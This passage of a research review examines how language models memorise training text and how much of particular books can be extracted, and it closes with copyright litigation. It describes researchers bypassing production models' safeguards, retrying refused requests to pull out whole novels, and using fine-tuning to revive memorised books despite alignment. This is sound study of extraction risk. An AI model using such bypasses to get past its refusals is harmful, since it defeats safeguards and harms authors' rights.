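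Prashanth and colleagues also tried to predict memorisation from properties of the text. They fitted a separate logistic regression for each group, using features such as the number of copies, the frequency of individual tokens, and how well the model predicted the prompt and the continuation. The separate regressions were more accurate overall than a single regression for all the text. However, precision was low for recollected text, so many of the passages flagged as memorised were not.

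The regressions also suggest why some rare passages are memorised. A rare passage was less likely to be memorised if it contained rare tokens, and more likely if its opening was hard to predict. An unusual opening may have only one continuation and so identify the passage, whereas a common opening can have many.

In the regressions, repetition beyond five copies seemed to have hardly any effect, whereas in the Hubble models going from 16 to 64 copies had a large effect. The regressions may hide the effect of further repetition because they also include how well the trained model predicts the text. Repetition improves that prediction, so the regressions can attribute the effect of extra copies to better prediction. They are also not strictly forecasts, because nobody can measure how well a model predicts the text until it has been trained.

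### Near-duplicates

Counts of exact copies leave out near-duplicates. Gan and colleagues report that Shilov and colleagues, in work on "mosaic memory", found that models can assemble a memorised passage from several similar or partly overlapping ones. A filter that deletes only exact duplicates would leave these passages in the data. This fits the experiments in the previous section, in which models completed passages that researchers had deleted from the training data.

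Near-duplicates don't always make exact recitation more likely. Prashanth and colleagues found that rare passages with many close variants were no more likely to be memorised than other rare passages, and were sometimes less likely. For example, two versions of a licence might be equally common and share the same opening, but differ in one later word. Greedy decoding can reproduce only one of them from that opening, even though both helped the model learn the rest of the text.

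Models can learn facts better from varied wording than from exact repetition. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased biographies instead of identical copies. An attacker who knew only a person's name could recover more personal details from the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases than from the one trained on identical copies, at least when there were many repetitions. But training on paraphrased test questions did not teach the model to answer the original ones. Removing exact duplicates may therefore stop a model from reciting a biography while leaving the person's details recoverable.

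### Is predictable text easier to memorise?

Text also varies in how much there is to memorise. Gan and colleagues discuss an "entropy–memorisation law" that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025. According to this law, models reproduce a text less closely when it has higher entropy, here a measure of how varied its tokens are.

*Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) trained models on random strings with different levels of entropy. The models were more accurate on low-entropy strings at first, but then memorised them more slowly than high-entropy ones. The early lead comes from guessing, because a model that has memorised nothing will still get half the letters right in a string that uses only two letters equally often, compared with about 4 percent in a string that uses all 26 equally often.

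The choice of measure can also reverse the answer. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on artificial languages and examined them at the point where they had learned the language best. It measured counterfactual memorisation, the effect of training on a particular string, and found that the models had memorised nearly all the strings in a high-entropy language but only some of those in a low-entropy one. A model can reproduce a predictable string largely from what it learned elsewhere in the training data, but it has to memorise an unpredictable string to reproduce it.

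### Can memorised text be kept apart?

Developers could worry less about forecasting memorisation if they could remove memorised passages after training. Wei and colleagues tried three existing removal methods on their largest model. All three weakened the model's memory of the chosen texts, but also damaged its memory of similar texts that it was supposed to keep.

Ghosal and colleagues, whose 2025 work Gan and colleagues also cover, train a model so that memorised text is easier to remove later. They assign each repeated sequence its own set of neurons, which are active whenever that sequence appears. Details specific to the sequence tend to collect in those neurons, while the shared neurons learn what is useful for other text. The developer can then switch off the assigned neurons with less damage to the model's general ability. The method controls memorisation by changing where the model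 stores a passage, but it doesn't predict which passages the model will memorise. The training program must also recognise each sequence when it returns, which could be difficult with near-duplicates.

In *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026) add a layer to already trained models, just before the output, to filter out fine detail. The layer made passages from four books harder to extract and kept performance on standard tests competitive. The original weights don't change, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model with this layer can remove it.

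### From averages to single passages

A developer might know from similar models that the main model will memorise about 1 percent of 1,000 private records, or ten records. If a small trial model had the same precision and recall as Pythia 1.4B, it would correctly identify five or six of the ten, with fewer than one false alarm on average. The developer could delete those records before the main training run, but the training data would still contain the four or five that the trial model missed.

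The real result would probably be worse, because most of the text that Pythia memorised was heavily repeated, and the precision and recall figures mainly reflect that text. Private records are more often rare, and the regressions by Prashanth and colleagues were least precise for rare text. Forecasts for single passages therefore don't yet meet the yardstick's third condition, even where forecasts of the average do.

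The developer can still lower the risk for all 1,000 records by removing extra copies and placing the records early in training. After training, calculating the probability of every record takes little compute compared with training a second model to predict which ones to check.

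## How much of a particular book can be recovered?

A model that memorises very little of its training data on average may still have memorised a whole novel. Suppose a model can reproduce 0.6 percent of the passages in a collection of 200,000 books of equal length. It may have memorised a few sentences from every book, or all of 1,200 books and nothing from the rest. The difference matters to an author who sues for copyright infringement, because courts generally judge infringement work by work.

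The 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues that tested the sentence from *The Great Gatsby* also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and other developers used for training. The extraction rate was about 0.6 percent, but the model had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*.

### Two hundred books in fourteen models

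To measure memorisation of a single book, Cooper and colleagues slide a 100-token window along its text. They use the first 50 tokens as the prefix and calculate the probability that the model generates the other 50. They then move the window forward ten characters and repeat the calculation, which gives about 27,000 tests for the 270,870 characters of *The Great Gatsby*. They overlap the windows this much because they usually don't know how a developer's training program divided the text, and a passage that is hard to extract from one starting point may be easy to extract from another.

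They then work out the share of the book that lies in at least one suffix with a probability of τ or more:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{1}{L}\left|\bigcup_{z:\,p_z\ge\tau}\text{span}(z)\right|$$

Here *L* is the length of the book in characters, and span(*z*) is the set of characters in the suffix of window *z*. A 50-token suffix has roughly 200 characters, so about 20 suffixes include any given character. The character counts as covered if extraction succeeds for any one of them, so coverage is generally higher than the simple success rate.

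The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. The training data for all three models included Books3, which contains both novels.

| Model | Book | τ = 1% | τ = 10% | τ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
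| LLaMA 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| LLaMA 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

At the study's usual threshold of 0.1 percent, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* is about 96 percent. LLaMA 1 65B is nearly as large but memorised far less of the book, so size alone can't explain the difference. Newer Llama models generally memorised more of a given book than older ones of similar size, but the study doesn't identify which change in training was responsible.

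Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models. They drew half at random and chose the rest deliberately, including works by the authors suing Meta, popular titles and obscure ones. The results therefore can't be extrapolated to all of Books3. For both LLaMA 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B, coverage was below 2 percent for most of the 200 books but above 10 percent for many others.

Coverage also varied between models from different developers. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, it was 49.1 percent with Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8 percent with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9 percent with DeepSeek V1 67B. Larger models didn't always memorise more. In the last column of the table, Pythia 12B has slightly higher coverage of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B, which has almost six times as many parameters. Coverage of that book is so low that both models may be reproducing little more than a copyright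 notice.

Coverage also depends on the length of the prompt. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage rose from about 12.5 percent with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80 percent with 800-token ones, so the shorter prefixes evidently missed most of what the model had memorised. But parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* stayed below the extraction threshold at every prefix length the researchers tried.

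They ran two kinds of control. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, recited only famous quotations from Coates's book, including a passage from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. The Llama models recited nothing from novels published in 2025, after their training, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations. For one of these novels, no other suffix had a probability above 10<sup>−15</sup>, a trillion times below the threshold. (Later work by Cooper and others used such books to set far lower thresholds, as described earlier.)

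Quotations may also raise the scores of books that were in the training data. Seven large models from four developers all memorised the same two regions of *Beloved*, which contain lines that many websites quote.

### Regenerating a whole book

High coverage doesn't mean that a reader could get the book out of the model. To recover half of the book with the sliding window, they would already need the other half to use as prefixes. They would also need up to a thousand attempts at each of the less probable passages, and would have no way of telling which output was right.

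Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter* from its opening. They gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the first sentence, and used beam search to produce 50 tokens at a time. The model continued from its own output, with at most the last 3,000 tokens as context, so any mistake could have made it diverge from the book. It tended to stop at the ends of chapters, and the researchers' program then inserted the number of the next chapter.

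This produced nearly the entire 304-page book. The output scored 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. Most differences were in spacing, capital letters and the marking of italics, and "Mum" sometimes became "Mom". The result is repeatable because beam search involves no random draws. But the researchers chose a book they already knew the model had memorised, and they describe it as an extreme case.

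### Production models

Beam search is rarely available on production models, whose developers may also have trained them not to recite books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether long passages could still be extracted. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried 13 books on four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They gave each model a short passage from the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, they first had to bypass the safeguards.

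The outputs ran to tens of thousands of words and often wandered away from the book and back again, so a test for exact matches would have been too strict. The researchers instead calculated near-verbatim recall:

1. Find all the stretches of output that match the book word for word, in the book's order.
2. Join neighbouring stretches if no more than two words separate them, and discard any that are still shorter than 20 words.
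3. Join the remaining stretches across gaps of up to ten words, and discard any with fewer than 100 matching words.
4. Add up the matching words that are left, *m*, and divide by the number of words in the book, |*B*|:

$$\text{near-verbatim recall}=\frac{m}{|B|}$$

The gaps must also be of similar length in the book and the output. Suppose an output matches 60 words, changes one, matches 30 more, changes eight, and matches another 50. Step 2 joins the first two stretches into one of 90 words. Step 3 joins this to the last 50, and the passage counts as 140 words. If the last stretch had only 15 words, step 2 would discard it, and the remaining 90 would not count because they fall short of 100. The measure also ignores text recited out of order, so it is more likely to underestimate extraction than to overestimate it.

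The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Each row describes one run, and the cost covers only the repeated requests to continue.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage (words) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

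Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94 percent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, although its version of *Gatsby* repeated many pages. But most experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less, even though the researchers had mainly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. A small percentage can still be a lot of text. The 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced comes to about 3,700 words.

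The 4.0 percent recovered from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter, after which the model refused to continue. When the researchers restarted at the beginning of each chapter and retried refused requests, they recovered more text from several books. The figure is therefore low partly because the model refused, and it doesn't measure how much the model had memorised.

As a control, the researchers used *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models were trained. As expected, none of the models could continue its opening, so the researchers never generated a long text for the control book and never tested the recall measure on one. GPT-4.1's attempt at *A Game of Thrones* is more informative about the measure, because the model wrote a scene with the novel's characters and events in different words and its recall was zero.

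Ahmed and colleagues reject any ranking of the four models. They used different settings for each, tuned them to increase extraction, and mostly reported a single run per book. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, changing two settings that discourage repetition greatly changed how much of *Harry Potter* they extracted. A higher extraction result could mean that a model memorised more, that its safeguards were weaker, or that the researchers found better settings for it.

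The researchers told the four companies about the results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. After the 90 days, the method still worked on some of the systems. There seem to be no comparable published tests of production models released in 2026, so nobody outside the companies can say whether current models are more resistant.

### Fine-tuning on one author and recovering others

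Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that ordinary-looking fine-tuning can also make models reproduce memorised books. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose, a plausible task for a writing assistant. They then gave the models summaries from books not in the fine-tuning data. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced long passages by unrelated authors.

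Liu and colleagues repeated the test on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* with other fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's. Fine-tuning on stories written by a language model recovered almost no long passages. They infer that fine-tuning revives memorised text when the fine-tuning material was already in the model's pretraining data, as Woolf's novels almost certainly were.

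That explanation is plausible, but Woolf's prose also differs from machine-written stories in style and difficulty. Fine-tuning on new literary fiction that the models could not have seen would separate the effect of familiarity from that of style. Either way, the synthetic stories taught the same task, so learning to expand summaries can't fully explain the long passages.

The best evidence on how alignment affects memorised text comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released both the base model and the aligned one. By the study's measure of coverage, which is looser than the ones above, the base model reproduced as much as 92 percent of a book, with passages of up to 2,680 words. The aligned model reproduced 10.5 to 24.5 percent of the books tested, and 49.7 to 80.3 percent after fine-tuning on Murakami.

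Murakami's novels don't contain the other authors' books, so the long passages must have been in the weights already. Alignment had made them harder to extract but had not erased them, as in the earlier comparison between ChatGPT and its sister model. But the fine-tuned model still reproduced less than the base model. Alignment may have erased some of the text, or the fine-tuning may just have failed to recover it.

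### How much did fine-tuning recover?

Liu and colleagues' best-known claim is that the fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90 percent of a book. Cooper (2026) calls this figure invalid in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper co-wrote the two studies of books described above and published the criticism after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using Liu and colleagues' paper in court.

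The claim rests on matches of only five words, whereas the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. For each excerpt of a book, the researchers generated 100 outputs and marked every word of the book that fell within a run of at least five matching words. A book with 300 excerpts gets 30,000 outputs, which contain about 100 times as much text as the book. With that much text, a phrase such as "two cups on the table" is likely to turn up by chance.

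The summaries may also reveal some of the wording. If a summary mentions two cups in a kitchen, a competent writer might produce the phrase about the table without having read the book. Liu and colleagues removed matches that also appeared in the prompt, but this doesn't remove phrases that the prompt only suggests.

Cooper adds that the paper lacks the control experiments needed to measure these false positives. Liu and colleagues do report two controls, which compare the test books with unrelated books and with the outputs generated for those unrelated books. They say that chance matches fall well below their results. These controls account for matches caused by common phrases, but not for those caused by hints in the summaries. Running the whole procedure on a novel published after the models were trained would account for both.

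When the ordinary aligned GPT-4o got the same kind of summaries, it covered an average of only 7.4 percent of a book, so hints alone didn't produce high coverage in that model. But a model fine-tuned to write like a novelist might make better use of the same hints, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the increase is memorised text.

Liu and colleagues also break down coverage by run length, which allows a stricter estimate. In the tests on authors outside the fine-tuning data, average coverage was 48.5 percent, but more than three-quarters of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 percent were in runs of 50 words or more. Multiplying 48.5 percent by 5.6 percent suggests that these longer runs cover roughly 3 percent of a typical book. The share is far higher for some books. GPT-4o covered 69 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 44 percent of *The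 Hunger Games* with runs of at least 50 words.

By the stricter count, the results look much like those from the other two studies, with little recovered from most books and a great deal from a few. Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine. Many of them probably didn't come from hints in the summaries either, because a model often recited a different part of the book from the one summarized, as in 40 percent of GPT-4o's passages longer than 20 words.

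The three models' coverage scores were strongly correlated across books (0.90 or more), which Liu and colleagues attribute to shared training data. But the models also received similar summaries, so a summary that contained more of a book's wording could have raised all three scores.

The researchers also searched two large collections of web text for the longest recovered passages. About 90 percent of those over 150 words had no exact match, which the researchers take as evidence that the developers trained on complete books. But only about 13 percent had no match when the search ignored capitals and punctuation, so most of the long passages were available on the web in a slightly different form. That 13 percent is better evidence of training on whole books, although the two collections don't cover the entire web.

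### Memorised works in court

In June 2025, courts in California decided two cases about training on copyrighted books, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both courts held that the training could be fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the plaintiffs in both cases lacked convincing evidence that the model could output substantial parts of their books. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the *Kadrey* court treated memorisation only as a possible harm to the market for the books and did not consider whether the weights were themselves copies.

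Better evidence would have helped some authors suing Meta much more than others. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised hardly any of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* but, with longer prompts, could reproduce most of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Cooper and colleagues therefore argue that class actions are a poor way to bring claims about memorisation, since members of a class must share the same basic facts.

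The regional court in Munich had evidence of recitation when it ruled against OpenAI on 11 November 2025. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, had sued over the lyrics of nine songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on them. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics almost unchanged when simply asked for them. The court concluded that the model contained copies, and held that GEMA did not have to show where in the weights the lyrics were.

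The court also considered the details of how memorisation works irrelevant. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* interprets the ruling to mean that a work counts as stored if suitable tools can make it perceptible again "with some probability". This standard is so low that even a passage that appears once in a billion attempts might meet it.

OpenAI has appealed to the higher regional court in Munich, and there is no sign yet of a decision. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026), OpenAI argues that the lower court misunderstood the technology, because models learn statistical relationships and do not store copies that anyone can simply call up. Both claims can be true of most training text but false of these nine songs.

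The same Munich court went further in a case against Suno, an American company whose AI system generates music. It found that Suno had infringed copyright by training in the United States as well as by storing and reproducing songs in Europe. It rejected a fair-use defence, partly because Suno had got around YouTube's download restrictions to obtain the songs. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reported on 31 July that Suno would have to pay damages. Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright* adds that the amount had not been set and that Suno was considering an appeal.

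The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which also discards some of the original. The comparison fits when a model reliably reproduces a song, but less well when it has memorised only fragments, because an MP3 file contains a version of the whole song.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, an English case about Stable Diffusion, the High Court held that the model's weights did not contain or reproduce Getty's pictures. Liu and colleagues suggest that evidence of copies in the weights might have changed the result. They explain that whether the weights contain copies matters so much outside the United States because copyright is territorial. A British court usually can't rule on copying that took place during training in America, but if the model itself contains copies, distributing it in Britain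 could infringe copyright there.

Lemley and Cooper expect American courts, under current law, to hold that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They find this functional approach unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these lawsuits, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

Under such a test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably count as containing a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. Production models are harder to classify. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced most of *Harry Potter* for $2.44 without a bypass of its safeguards, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only after a bypass and at a cost far above the price of the book. Fine-tuned models are also hard to classify, because the customer has changed the weights before extracting anything.

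The answer could also change while the weights stay the same. A passage could become easy to recover with a better extraction method, or hard to recover from the company's service after it adds a filter. Developers of open-weight models can't rely on such a filter. If the weights count as a copy, each download may distribute another copy. Cooper and colleagues conservatively assume a million downloads of Llama 3.1 70B. American courts can award up to $150,000 in statutory damages for each infringed work and order the destruction of infringing copies.
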